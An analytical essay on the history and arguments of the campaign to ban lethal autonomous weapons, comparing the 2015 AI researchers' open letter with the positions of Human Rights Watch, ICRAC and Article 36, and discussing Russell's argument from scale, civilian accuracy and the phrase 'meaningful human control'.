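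Tegmark worried about weapons that leave no person in a position to refuse. *Why Banning Killer AI Is Easier Said Than Done*, an extract from his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, describes two Cold War incidents. In 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba decided to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, one of three officers who had to consent, refused. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his commanders that it was a false alarm, although he could not know this. Tegmark asks what would have happened if a machine following the proper protocol had been in either man's place.

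Human Rights Watch also valued the soldier who disobeys, because he spares the people in front of him, whereas Tegmark's examples, Arkhipov and Petrov, may have prevented a nuclear war. Nuclear command differs from using a drone over a battlefield, but the examples show why someone mainly concerned about global catastrophe might want to keep people in charge of weapons.

### Russell's argument from scale

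Russell developed the letter's argument into a broader one, set out most fully in his 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. He starts from the point that nobody has to supervise each weapon. If one person can properly supervise five weapons at a time, a hundred people can carry out at most five hundred attacks at once, however many weapons they own. If the weapons need no supervision, the number of attacks depends on how many weapons the group can afford to buy and launch, even if it has only two or three people.

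Computer scientists call a system "scalable" if it can do a thousand times as much work with a thousand times as much hardware. Russell's example in the podcast was Google, which answers billions of searches by adding computers rather than staff. *Robots in war* (Russell 2016), an article for the World Economic Forum, applies the idea to the Kalashnikov. A million of these rifles can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and feeding, paying and commanding those soldiers takes something close to a whole state. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them.

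The letter had used the Kalashnikov differently, as an example of a weapon that is cheap and found everywhere. Russell added that autonomous weapons could be as cheap and widespread as rifles without needing an army to carry them, so he described them as potential weapons of mass destruction.

He thought autonomous weapons could be worse than nuclear weapons in two respects. The first use of a nuclear weapon in a war would cross a line that everyone recognises and no state has crossed since 1945, but an attack with autonomous weapons could grow from a hundred deaths to a thousand and then to a hundred thousand with no obvious stopping point. The attacker could also choose the victims, for example all the men of a city or all the members of a religious group, and would leave the buildings standing. This might make the weapons more tempting to use than a bomb that leaves the victor with ruins.

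Kallenborn agreed that large swarms of drones could count as weapons of mass destruction, but he rated them below nuclear weapons. He thought an extremely large attack might match the bombs dropped on Japan in 1945, but not the largest hydrogen bombs. Russell made a stronger claim to the Lords in 2023, comparing the lethal effect of such weapons, launched in very large numbers, to that of a hydrogen bomb.

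Russell told the Dutch parliamentarians that the potential for mass destruction was "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". This is partly true, because autonomy removes the limit set by the number of human supervisors. But autonomy does not make a weapon cheap, small or hard to defend against, and a weapon must be some of these before a few people can use it for mass killing. The guns that defend warships are autonomous, and nobody could use them to massacre a city. Russell accepts something close to this, since he told the Lords that his argument applied particularly to weapons aimed at people and that there were "different arguments" for submarines and fighter aircraft. The argument from scale therefore supports a narrower ban than the one the letter requested.

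He also told the Lords that this was the AI community's "principal argument", and that many leaders of the field had signed open letters stating it. The 2015 letter states only part of the argument. It covers the weapons' low cost, their spread and their use for selective killing, but does not use the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" or mention that a few people could launch an unlimited number of them. The thousands of researchers who signed it had endorsed the forecast of an arms race, but not necessarily the argument from scale.

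### Whether accurate weapons would answer the objection

Governments opposed to a ban have often replied that autonomy can protect civilians. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the treaty talks, argues that identifying and engaging targets automatically would let armed forces hit what they intend to hit, with fewer weapons and smaller explosions. It concludes that states should encourage the technology and not "stigmatize or ban" it. In September 2020 the United States (2020) proposed that the expert group in Geneva catalogue such benefits.

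By 2024 the United States was arguing, in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, that new bans could be "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective", because armies would go on using older "dumb" weapons that put civilians at greater risk. It also rejected the idea that a weapon must be able to apply the law. The law binds the people who use a weapon, so in the American view they need only have good reason to rely on the weapon. The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* similarly suggested that autonomous systems could improve compliance with the law and better protect civilians.

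The American evidence is weaker than the argument. One of the 2018 paper's main examples is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This shows the value of precision, but not of autonomous targeting, because people had chosen the bridge as the target. People also choose the targets for the paper's missiles that lock on after launch, which the ICRC does not count as autonomous. A few of the examples do fit the ICRC's definition, including munitions that detect tanks themselves and the land version of the Phalanx gun, but neither has to pick out fighters in a crowd. Britain's submission emphasises better evidence and analysis for decision-makers, which an army could have without letting a weapon choose its targets.

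The claim could still become true as the technology improves. In its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned against basing the case for a ban on the current state of technology. If sensors can help a self-driving car avoid pedestrians, they might help a weapon avoid civilians.

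Greater accuracy would weaken the argument from accidental deaths more than the other arguments for a ban. If a machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers in the same situations, Docherty's example of the frightened mother would become a reason to prefer the machine.

Even so, the number of civilians killed depends on how often armies attack as well as how accurate their weapons are. If a new weapon kills half as many civilians per attack but armies attack three times as often, 50% more civilians will die in total. Russell made this point in 2016 against Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who thought robots could obey the law better than soldiers. Russell wrote that Arkin's argument assumes robots would fight in exactly the situations where soldiers now fight, and compared this to assuming that armies would use cruise missiles only where they had once used spears.

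Kallenborn also pointed out that even a small error rate produces many errors in a very large attack. If one weapon in a hundred picked the wrong target, ten thousand weapons would make a hundred mistakes. Weapons that share information could also pass a mistake on to one another. The underlying problem of recognition remained in 2023, when Russell told the Lords about experiments in which researchers fooled image-recognition software by making nearly invisible changes to an object. In one of them, the software took a plastic turtle for a rifle. An enemy would have good reason to try such tricks.

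None of this affects the argument from dignity, which Tegmark now also uses. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) describes fully autonomous weapons as affronts to "our dignity and liberty".

Greater accuracy increases the danger of selective mass killing. A warlord who wants to kill one ethnic group has little use for a weapon that cannot tell ethnic groups apart, but weapons become more useful to him as they get better at sorting people. A weapon needs much the same ability to spare civilians as to find them. In the 2021 podcast, Russell said that engineers could certainly build careful weapons, but that others could build weapons to attack civilians deliberately.

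Russell and Tegmark used almost the same words to answer an objection Arkin's supporters might raise, that responsible armies would program their weapons to obey the law. They thought it inconsistent to claim that trained soldiers break the rules of war so often that robots would do better, while trusting dictators and terrorists never to use robots to break those rules. Tegmark added that if states doubt they can enforce a ban, they should doubt even more that they can make everyone's weapons ethical.

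This is not strictly a contradiction, because an American general can believe that precise weapons would make American attacks less deadly for civilians without believing anything about how terrorists would behave. Russell's argument depends on the further claim that weapons developed by responsible armies will end up with everyone else. He called the failure to consider this the "sole ownership fallacy". He told the Lords that people who say autonomous weapons keep soldiers out of danger forget that the enemy will have them too.

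UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, also responded to the claim about protecting civilians. It asked the British government to publish any research behind its claim that a ban would be counterproductive, and argued that a ban on the weapons need not stop the development of technology that protects civilians. An army could, for instance, use AI to warn a commander that there are families in a building and still leave the decision to attack to the commander. This answers the argument from better information, but not a government that thinks a machine would choose targets better than a person. Against that claim, the campaign has to rely on arguments about dignity or the wider consequences.

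Campaigners have also begun to warn that accurate target selection is itself a danger. UNA-UK reports that Andy Bailey of the campaign's British branch has spoken of weapons that would pick out people by face recognition or by a score based on their personal data. His examples were "Gospel" and "Lavender", two systems that reportedly score individuals as possible targets. Both only recommend targets, so they are not autonomous weapons, but they show why a campaigner might fear a machine that identifies people well. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover the weapons Russell fears most, and in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Article 36 calls such a ban critical for protecting civilians.

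### Accidents or self-interest

Russell wrote in 2022 that he had come to see the campaign's focus on accidental targeting as "a strategic mistake". He thought the debate over whether the weapons could hit the right targets had distracted both sides from what the weapons would do to warfare, the balance of power and everyone's security.

In 2016 Russell still thought that a robot probably couldn't make the legal judgements. By 2019 he thought it could probably tell combatants from civilians in most situations, but not judge proportionality or necessity. He told the Dutch parliamentarians that obeying the law would not be enough to justify an arms race. He also disagreed with Human Rights Watch about the accountability gap. He argued that an operator who could have predicted an unlawful attack is guilty, and that if nobody could have predicted it, the operator was negligent to launch the weapon.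 That shows who deserves blame, but it doesn't fully answer Human Rights Watch, because war crimes generally require more than negligence.

Stuart Russell had little faith in moral appeals alone, because governments distrust one another's morals. When he addressed the treaty meeting in Geneva in April 2015, he argued that a ban was in governments' own interest, and he cited biological weapons as a precedent. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that these could become cheap weapons of mass extermination. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 after becoming convinced that they would reduce American security. Britain then helped to start the negotiations that led to a treaty.

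Two weaknesses in the precedent came up in the 2021 podcast. Russell acknowledged that the Soviet Union had expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty, which had no verification system. Kallenborn observed that armed forces gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because they could not control whom the weapons would harm. An accurate autonomous weapon would not have that drawback. The selectivity that alarms Russell therefore gives generals a reason to want the weapon, and makes it harder to renounce than biological weapons were for Nixon.

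Russell was disappointed by his reception in Geneva, where he was very popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not with the Americans or the British. He was telling the strongest states that cheap weapons would take away their advantage, so if the diplomats had all accepted his argument, the Americans and British should have been more receptive than the others. He suspected that they wanted to stay ahead of any enemy that developed AI weapons. He was still making the argument in 2023, when he told the Lords that if the weapons could decide a war, Britain was following a policy of "military suicide", because it promised not to develop them while insisting that its enemies be free to do so.

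The campaign's emphasis on accidents was more effective than Russell's criticism suggests. He acknowledged that accidents were one of the main concerns that led to the first treaty talks in 2014. The emphasis also suited the forum, where diplomats could discuss the rule of distinction without a new mandate. The campaign had other arguments too, and Human Rights Watch had also warned about dictators with obedient machines.

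Another point in Russell's evidence to the Lords favours the campaign. He said that most people in AI were surprised by how slowly armed forces had introduced autonomous weapons, and he attributed the delay partly to legal caution. American policymakers had told him they were concerned about breaking humanitarian law, especially by failing to tell civilians from combatants. He traced this worry to the warning in Christof Heyns's 2013 report to the UN. If he is right, the argument he called a mistake had helped to delay the weapons. As their accuracy improved, that argument would lose that effect and his own would become stronger.

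By November 2026 the Future of Life Institute was using both arguments together. In its statement after the review conference, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark said that autonomous weapons were killing innocent civilians and spreading to "bad actors".

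## How the letter brought the two groups together

### An email and a scientists' call

The first contact came in February 2013, before FLI existed and two months before the campaign launched in London. HRW emailed Stuart Russell to ask for his support, warning that robots might shoot children playing with toy guns and that no compassion would hold the robots back. Russell already belonged to HRW's Northern California committee, and he knew more about arms control than most computer scientists because he had spent more than a decade working on how to verify the nuclear test ban treaty. Still, the email puzzled him, because HRW had spent over forty years investigating atrocities committed by humans.

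Russell replied by suggesting a professional code against designing algorithms that can decide to kill. Such a code would bind the people who write the software, whatever their governments want, whereas the treaty HRW sought would bind the governments themselves. By July 2015 Russell was publicly asking for a ban instead of a code. The letter's signatories did not promise to refuse weapons work themselves, though the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics had declared in 2014 that it would not work towards fully autonomous weapons. Steve Goose noted the firm's declaration in an article for computer scientists that Human Rights Watch (2015) also published.

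Russell's essay gets the order of two reports wrong. He writes that a 2013 UN report warned about accidental attacks on civilians, and that this warning led to HRW's report, with its toy guns. But HRW published "Losing Humanity" in November 2012, and the UN Human Rights Council debated Christof Heyns's report in May 2013, a date that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Briefing* (2015) confirms. The email that Russell received in February 2013 already mentioned the toy guns. Russell counts the fear of accidental attacks among the main concerns that led to the first treaty talks in 2014. HRW raised this fear six months before Heyns did, so it probably deserves some of the credit for those talks.

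The campaign also sought out more AI researchers. On 16 October 2013 ICRAC released a statement calling for a ban, with 272 signatures from 37 countries. *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (Sharkey, 2013) named some of the better-known signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI; Alan Bundy of Edinburgh; Bart Selman of Cornell; and James Hendler, a former chief scientist in the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, who studies how people and computers interact, signed both this statement and the 2015 letter.

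ICRAC's statement is closer to the humanitarian case than to the one the researchers made in 2015. *The Scientists' Call* (Sauer, 2012) gives the full text, on a page that ICRAC first dated eleven months before the release. The signatories feared that robots would undermine human responsibility for the use of force and make it harder to tell who was accountable. They saw no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately or judge proportionality, so they doubted that the weapons could meet the legal requirements. They also asked how machines running complex algorithms would interact in battle, since this might start or worsen a conflict. They mentioned proliferation, but not an arms race.

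Some signatories explained their reasons in comments that Sharkey published with the statement, and a few of these reasons resemble arguments later made in the 2015 letter. Hendler warned of ruthless dictators with unfeeling killing machines. Hinton wrote that AI could improve people's lives in many ways, and that researchers should push for those uses by supporting a ban. Some AI researchers were therefore already making the arguments that became prominent in 2015, but ICRAC had not included them in the text that everybody signed.

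Five days after the release, the campaign took the statement to the UN in New York. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Start International Talks on Killer Robots* (2013) quotes at length the passage about the lack of scientific evidence. The campaign wanted the computer scientists mainly as expert witnesses for its legal argument, because they could say with authority that nobody knew how to make a robot that could tell civilians from fighters.

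### From San Juan to Geneva

In January 2015 people from the campaign spoke to AI and technology audiences three times. Heather Roff gave her talk on autonomous weapons at FLI's conference in San Juan, at FLI's invitation. Kenneth Roth, the executive director of HRW, argued for a ban on a panel about AI and robotics at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Goose debated Ronald Arkin in Austin at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scholarly societies. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015) lists all three events in the run-up to the second round of treaty talks.

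The campaign also welcomed the document attached to FLI's January letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which Russell co-wrote. It asks how to define "meaningful human control" over weapons, and Stop Killer Robots was soon quoting the passages where the phrase appears. The two groups used the phrase somewhat differently. Article 36's *Need for meaningful human control over weapons highlighted by AI experts* uses it to mean that people go through legal decision-making and moral reasoning for each individual attack. *Research Priorities* also applies it to AI systems in general, where the question is whether somebody who has built a system wrongly can still fix it once it is running. An officer who can switch off a malfunctioning weapon has control in this second sense, but may never have considered any of the attacks the weapon was about to make.

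Ninety countries attended the second round of talks in Geneva from 13 to 17 April 2015, and the campaign sent a delegation of 50. Russell spoke as an invited expert in the first technical session, and Roff spoke in the next session the following morning.

Russell told the diplomats that autonomy was easy to define. He later explained that an autonomous weapon is autonomous in the way a chess program is. People write the program and press "start", but the program chooses the moves, often in positions nobody has seen before. He also said that it should be possible to examine a weapon's hardware or software and decide whether it allowed meaningful human control. This was optimistic, because an owner can change the software after an inspection. Russell later proposed design rules to deal with that problem.

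An ICRAC member who was in the room described the talk in The New Atlantis (2015). Russell showed a film of small drones building a structure together, directed by AI software. He said that the humanoid killer robots in films would be embarrassingly slow and inaccurate compared with what engineers could soon build. He complained that the delegates were considering only near-future weapons, and urged them to ask where the arms race would end and whether humanity would want to end up there. The letter's signatories reasoned the same way three months later, when they described the "endpoint" of the technology and worked back to what governments should do now.

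Wareham records that ICRAC asked Russell about the AI community's position on the weapons. He said the community was in the process of taking one and would risk its reputation by staying silent. According to Goose, Russell also told the delegates that several professional associations were moving towards votes. The letter was a quicker way to take a position. Its signatories included 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations, though their signatures did not mean that the members had voted for it.

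Roff's panel dealt with the military reasons for and against the weapons. It covered risks including arms races, the spread of the weapons to armed groups, and their use by police. In its opening statement that week, ICRAC had also warned of arms races and raised concerns about human dignity and the public conscience. The campaign was therefore already talking about arms races before the letter, although it had given them less prominence than the researchers would.

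Russell writes that after the Geneva meeting, treaty supporters in the AI community saw that they would "need more than PowerPoint presentations" to win the argument.

### A grant, and the drafting of the letter

The Geneva meeting also exposed a weakness in the campaign's favourite phrase, "meaningful human control". Wareham counted 18 states that showed interest in the idea during the opening debate, but France called it too vague and India said its doubts had deepened. Pakistan, which supported a ban, admitted that it found the idea confusing. Switzerland observed that adjectives such as "meaningful", "effective" and "adequate" mean nothing by themselves.

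FLI was by then choosing the recipients of its first research grants. Elon Musk had given $10 million in January for research along the lines of the first open letter. Future of Life Institute (2015) announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker. Most of the money was for research on AI safety. One grant went to Roff for a project with Article 36 on what meaningful human control should mean. Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* lists the amount as $136,918, about 2% of the total.

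Roff and Article 36 planned to bring together engineers, lawyers, ethicists and diplomats, and to build a public dataset of weapons that were already partly autonomous. Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* explains that the dataset was meant to show how such weapons worked in practice and how people kept control of them. Article 36 would then pass the results directly to diplomats. The sum was small by the standards of FLI's programme, but it paid a founding member of the campaign to develop the campaign's central idea with money for AI safety.

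One result was a briefing paper for the third round of talks, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016). Roff and Moyes derive the requirement for human control from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that pressing a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target, without clearly understanding what is happening, is not enough for control.

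The second premise extends the idea of meaningful control to weapons that are not autonomous by the letter's definition. If a person presses the button for every shot, the weapon is not choosing and attacking targets without human intervention, yet Roff and Moyes would still say that meaningful control is missing. Wareham had written in 2015 that the demand for control simply mirrored the demand for a ban, stating what governments must do instead of what they must not do. On Roff and Moyes's account, the two demands do not match exactly, since a government could give up every autonomous weapon and still lack meaningful control over the weapons it kept.

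Roff, a member of one of the campaign's founding organisations, also helped to draft the letter, as Article 36's *AI experts call for autonomous weapons to be banned* mentions. FLI awarded her a grant that same summer. The idea for the letter was Russell's, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), and Toby Walsh also worked on the text. Roff's involvement makes it less surprising that the letter ends with the words "meaningful human control", although Russell and Max Tegmark had already used the phrase in January.

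The connection was close, but it depended on very few people. Nothing suggests that most of the signatories had dealt with the campaign before, and they could not have learned about it from the letter, which does not mention the campaign, the UN or the treaty talks. Communications of the ACM (2015), a magazine for computing professionals, reported that the signatories were urging the UN to support a ban. Walsh told the magazine that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along", but the text names no forum.

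### How the campaign used the letter

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots responded on the day of the letter's release with *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), which welcomed the letter as an addition to a fast-growing global movement and summarised it almost sentence by sentence. The campaign did not add its own arguments about law, accountability or dignity. It did point out that Russell and Roff had both signed the letter and addressed the treaty talks in April, which tied the letter to a diplomatic process that the letter does not mention.

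The campaign noted that the press had concentrated on Musk, Stephen Hawking, Noam Chomsky and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. It also mentioned Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his colleagues, and listed ten women who had signed, among them Barbara Grosz of Harvard, Francesca Rossi of Padua, Martha Pollack of Michigan and Suchman. FLI's newsletter that August named six individual signatories, all men.

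The campaign had reason to care about gender balance. All 18 experts who presented at the first round of talks in 2014 were men, and Wareham had recorded that Russell's panel was the only all-male one in 2015. When the campaign reissued the letter, it made its own selection of 14 notable signatories, six of whom were women. That copy (Future of Life Institute, 2015) gives a total of 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers.

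Signature counts vary with the date and whom the source includes. On the day of release, Goose wrote of more than 1,000 AI professionals and others. A day later, Tegmark reported over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 other people. The campaign counted 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others as of 15 January 2016, and Russell later gave figures of 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others. Even the January 2016 count of researchers was eleven times the number who had signed ICRAC's statement.

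On 20 October 2015 the campaign held a briefing at the UN in New York, with Walsh as its special guest. The other speakers were Wareham, Richard Moyes of Article 36, and Ian Kerr, a law professor and ICRAC member who had signed the letter. Three of the four speakers had drafted the letter, signed it or worked on the FLI grant. Walsh warned that some worrying technologies were at best a few years away, according to Truthdig's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Warns U.N. of AI Threat*, which took his remarks from the Guardian.

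The campaign's written material for that month cites the researchers mainly as a count of supporters. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Time for More Serious Action on Killer Robots* (2015) lists "approximately 2,800" AI and robotics experts among the supporters of a ban, together with eight governments and the European Parliament, 21 Nobel peace laureates and more than 70 religious leaders. It sensibly leaves out the many thousands of signatories who were not researchers, since their signatures carried no special authority. The list no longer includes ICRAC's 272 scientists, whom the campaign had brought to the UN two years earlier.

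The press release still gives the campaign's own reasons for a ban and does not mention the letter's warnings about an arms race or "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". In it, Miriam Struyk of the Dutch peace organisation PAX called it morally unacceptable to let a machine decide to take a human life. When Wareham addressed the General Assembly's disarmament committee that month, she mentioned AI experts in one sentence, as people who endorsed a ban, and then turned to the mandate the campaign wanted for the next talks. In the speech, published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), she said that killer robots were not "inevitable" but that a ban on them was. The signatories had used the same word for the arms race they expected if a major power pushed ahead with such weapons.

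Goose used more of the researchers' reasoning when he wrote for the computing profession. He quoted the letter on the arms race and the danger of a backlash against AI, and said that many people in the AI community had focused on the security argument. He then raised dignity, the Martens clause, distinction, proportionality and accountability, none of which appear in the letter. He concluded that all these concerns "taken together" had led to the call for a ban. He also told his readers that the campaign needed their expertise to make the ban effective, and that they should not avoid the subject in the name of pure science.

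### The wording compared

The table sets the letter beside the campaign's press releases of October 2013 and October 2015, ICRAC's statement, and Goose's article.

| Subject | The letter | The campaign and its members |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention" | The same words in 2013, after "once activated" |
| Demand for a ban | A ban on "offensive" autonomous weapons | A treaty banning development, production and use, according to Human Rights Watch; national laws as well |
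| Meaningful human control | Describes the weapons to ban as those beyond it; no definition | A principle that new law should establish for "targeting and attack decisions" |
| Treaty precedents | Chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space, blinding lasers | Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions; chemical and biological weapons in the text from Sauer |
| Arms race | The key question for humanity | One danger among several in Goose's article; absent from the October 2015 press release |
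| Civilians | Possible victims of dictators and ethnic cleansing; AI could also make battlefields safer for them | People whom a machine may fail to recognise or may harm out of proportion |
| Law | A passing remark that deployment is feasible "practically if not legally" | Humanitarian law, human rights law and the Martens clause |
| Accountability | Not mentioned | Nobody may be answerable for what the weapon does |
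| Dignity | Not mentioned | A machine should never decide to kill a person |

The definitions are nearly identical, but the researchers did not necessarily copy the campaign. The Pentagon's policy of November 2012 had defined autonomous weapons in much the same way, and by 2015 everybody in the debate was using some version of that definition. The researchers added the example of an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet certain criteria, and they excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The campaign had avoided being too exact about which weapons to exclude.

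The letter's clearest borrowing is the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36 had promoted the phrase in the treaty talks, and it reached the letter through people who knew those talks well. But the researchers used it only in passing, to describe the weapons they wanted to ban, while the campaign wanted governments to accept it as a rule. The letter does not explain what a commander has to know or decide to be in control.

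The two groups' demands for a ban differed in scope. The researchers did not specify whether governments should stop developing the weapons or only stop using them, although FLI's newsletter described the letter as advocating a ban on development. They also limited the ban to "offensive" weapons. When the campaign welcomed the letter, it left that word out of its opening sentence and quoted it only later. In July 2015 that difference apparently mattered less to the campaign than the support of so many experts.

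Both groups cited the protocol on blinding lasers. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions were the campaign's main models, but the letter mentions neither weapon, probably because its signatories wanted examples of scientists who had turned against the misuse of their own field. Chemists, biologists and physicists had done so, whereas the movement against landmines drew on aid workers, lawyers and survivors. ICRAC, a scholars' group inside the humanitarian campaign, included both kinds of precedent in its statement.

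The campaign feared that autonomous weapons would kill civilians their owners did not mean to kill, whereas the signatories feared that the weapons would kill exactly the civilians their owners chose. The signatories also left out a danger that ICRAC had stressed since 2013, that rival machines could react to one another and start or escalate a war nobody ordered. This omission is harder to explain than their silence about law, because computer scientists are well qualified to judge how algorithms interact. They may have left it out because a four-paragraph letter had room for only one main danger.

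The researchers mainly gave the campaign their authority and their judgement that the weapons were years rather than decades away. The letter's arguments were less new to the campaign, except for the argument that the weapons endangered AI's reputation. The campaign could quote that argument with approval but could hardly adopt it as a humanitarian one.

### Asaro's article in *Scientific American*

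A week after the letter came out, Peter Asaro, a philosopher, founder of ICRAC and spokesman for the campaign, tried to combine the letter's arguments with the campaign's in a Scientific American article, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015). It appeared in the week of the seventieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima.

Asaro compares the letter to the appeal against nuclear weapons that Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and nine other prominent signatories issued in 1955. In both cases, he argues, the people who knew most about a technology were among the most worried about it. The comparison also connected the campaign to earlier opposition to nuclear weapons, because the Pugwash Conferences grew out of the 1955 appeal and Pugwash sat on the campaign's steering committee. But nuclear bombs had already destroyed two cities by 1955, whereas the AI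 researchers were making a forecast. They were much better qualified to judge whether engineers could build the weapons than whether governments would race to acquire them.

Asaro begins with the campaign's arguments. He doubts that algorithms could tell civilians from combatants or judge whether force is proportionate, and he warns that nobody would be responsible for the resulting deaths. He then credits the letter with pointing out the threats to global stability. He lists arms races and the temptation to go to war when fewer soldiers are at risk, which are both in the letter. He also lists two threats that the letter doesn't mention, weapons that an enemy hacks and turns on their owners and weapons that escalate a conflict automatically. The point about automatic escalation comes from the statement his own organisation released in 2013.

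Stuart Russell and Asaro also mean different things by "mass destruction." Russell thinks autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because a few people could deliberately launch a million of them. Asaro imagines autonomous weapons fighting each other, with unpredictable results that could accidentally destroy civilians and the environment on a huge scale. These dangers call for different precautions. A limit on small, cheap weapons that target people would help prevent the massacre Russell fears but do little to stop two navies' autonomous ships from starting a war. A reader who came to the article from the letter could easily miss this difference.

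Asaro turns last to what he calls a profound moral question, asking in several ways what value human life has in a world where machines decide who lives and who dies. This moral objection does not depend on the danger of mass destruction, because it applies even when a single robot lawfully kills a single soldier. An agreement between governments to keep their arsenals small would therefore answer much of the argument about mass destruction but none of the moral objection. The complete ban Asaro asks for would satisfy both.

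The two cases are most alike in Asaro's account of why arms races happen. He argues that states pursue a short-term advantage and damage everyone's long-term interests, including their own. Russell had made a similar appeal to the self-interest of diplomats in Geneva. Asaro also argues that people who have the chance to create a world without these weapons have a moral duty to work towards it. He reports, as the letter did not, that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had held two meetings on the subject and that a coalition of 54 organisations was pressing the convention's members to negotiate a treaty.

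He continued to combine the two kinds of argument in an interview with The New Daily. He warned of hacking and of conflicts that escalate without human approval, and he objected to giving an "opaque and unaccountable algorithm" the authority to kill people. Stanford CIS's *Why killer robots 'must be stopped'* reproduces part of the interview.

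## Which weapons to ban, and in what words

A complete ban would have satisfied everyone whose arguments Asaro was combining, but the letter's signatories had not quite asked for one. They wanted to ban "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", while the campaign wanted governments to outlaw the development, production and use of all fully autonomous weapons. Neither group emphasized the difference in 2015, and it is easy to miss without comparing which weapons each ban would cover.

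### Three weapons under two wordings

Human Rights Watch (HRW) classified robotic weapons by the role a person plays in using them. *The Case Against Killer Robots* (2012), the full text of *Losing Humanity*, describes weapons that fire only on a person's command as having a human "in the loop". A weapon with a human "on the loop" picks its targets and fires while an operator watches and can overrule it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes. HRW's proposed ban covered weapons with the human out of the loop, and those with a human on the loop who could not really intervene. The 2015 letter's signatories instead judged weapons by whether they were offensive and whether they were beyond meaningful human control.

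Israel's Iron Dome, a missile defence battery, was already in service in 2012. Its radar detects rockets and shells up to 70 kilometres away, and within a split second the system recommends a response to an operator, who must decide immediately whether to fire. HRW doubted the value of such decisions, citing the military writer Peter W. Singer on a similar American gun, whose operators had half a second to overrule the machine and were rarely willing to. On HRW's test, supervision that limited ought to make a weapon fully autonomous. HRW avoided this result by calling missile defences "automatic", as it did ships' guns. But that term implies a predictable setting, which is a strained description of the sky over a city under rocket fire, and HRW itself noted that shrapnel from a successful interception could hurt civilians. The signatories' wording exempts the battery more simply, since shooting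 down rockets is not offensive.

Hardly anyone in the debate wanted to ban these batteries. Frank Sauer of ICRAC wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (October 2016) that it might be reasonable to exempt systems that protect human life by firing exclusively at incoming munitions. Russell later called missile defences "autonomous but not lethal", because they target missiles, not people. Sauer's "exclusively" matters because the Phalanx gun can also fire at aircraft, which may have pilots.

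A sentry gun is harder to classify. In 2010 South Korea installed several SGR-1 robots, at $200,000 each, along the Demilitarized Zone for testing. Heat and motion sensors detect people up to two miles away by day. A soldier in a command centre speaks to the person and decides whether to fire a machine gun or a grenade launcher. Used like this, the gun would be legal under both wordings. But the journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers reported that the robot also had an automatic mode, in which it could make the decision itself. HRW's ban would forbid using that mode, and might also forbid building it, because HRW wanted to outlaw development and production too.

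The signatories' ban might well allow it. The gun stands on its owner's side of the border and fires at intruders, so any government would call it defensive. A government could say the same of guns that stop its own citizens from leaving, although the signatories had warned about dictators using such weapons to control their people. The word "offensive" therefore exempts missile defences, but also some weapons that the signatories surely wanted to ban. It also has little basis in humanitarian law, which defines an attack as violence against the enemy "whether in offence or in defence". Governments found the word useful, however. In March 2013 a British defence minister promised that no planned "offensive systems" would be able to attack targets without a human taking part in the decision.

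Both groups would have banned a small drone that hunts people, like the armed quadcopter in the letter. But the word "offensive" leaves a gap even here, because an army could set the same drone to circle its own base and kill anyone who climbed the fence. In his Scientific American article, Asaro described offensive autonomous weapons as those that could target and fire without meaningful human control. If "offensive" means only that, the ban covers the drone over the base and the sentry gun in automatic mode. It also covers missile defences unless their operators have meaningful control, so its scope depends on what counts as "meaningful".

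### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The British organisation Article 36 developed the phrase "meaningful human control" in a dispute with its own government. In March 2013 the defence minister Lord Astor told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". Yet a Ministry of Defence doctrine note from 2011 had described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal if the system had properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) points out that somebody always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission. A promise of "human control" could therefore be true of almost any weapon, and Article 36 added "meaningful" so that the promise would rule some weapons out.

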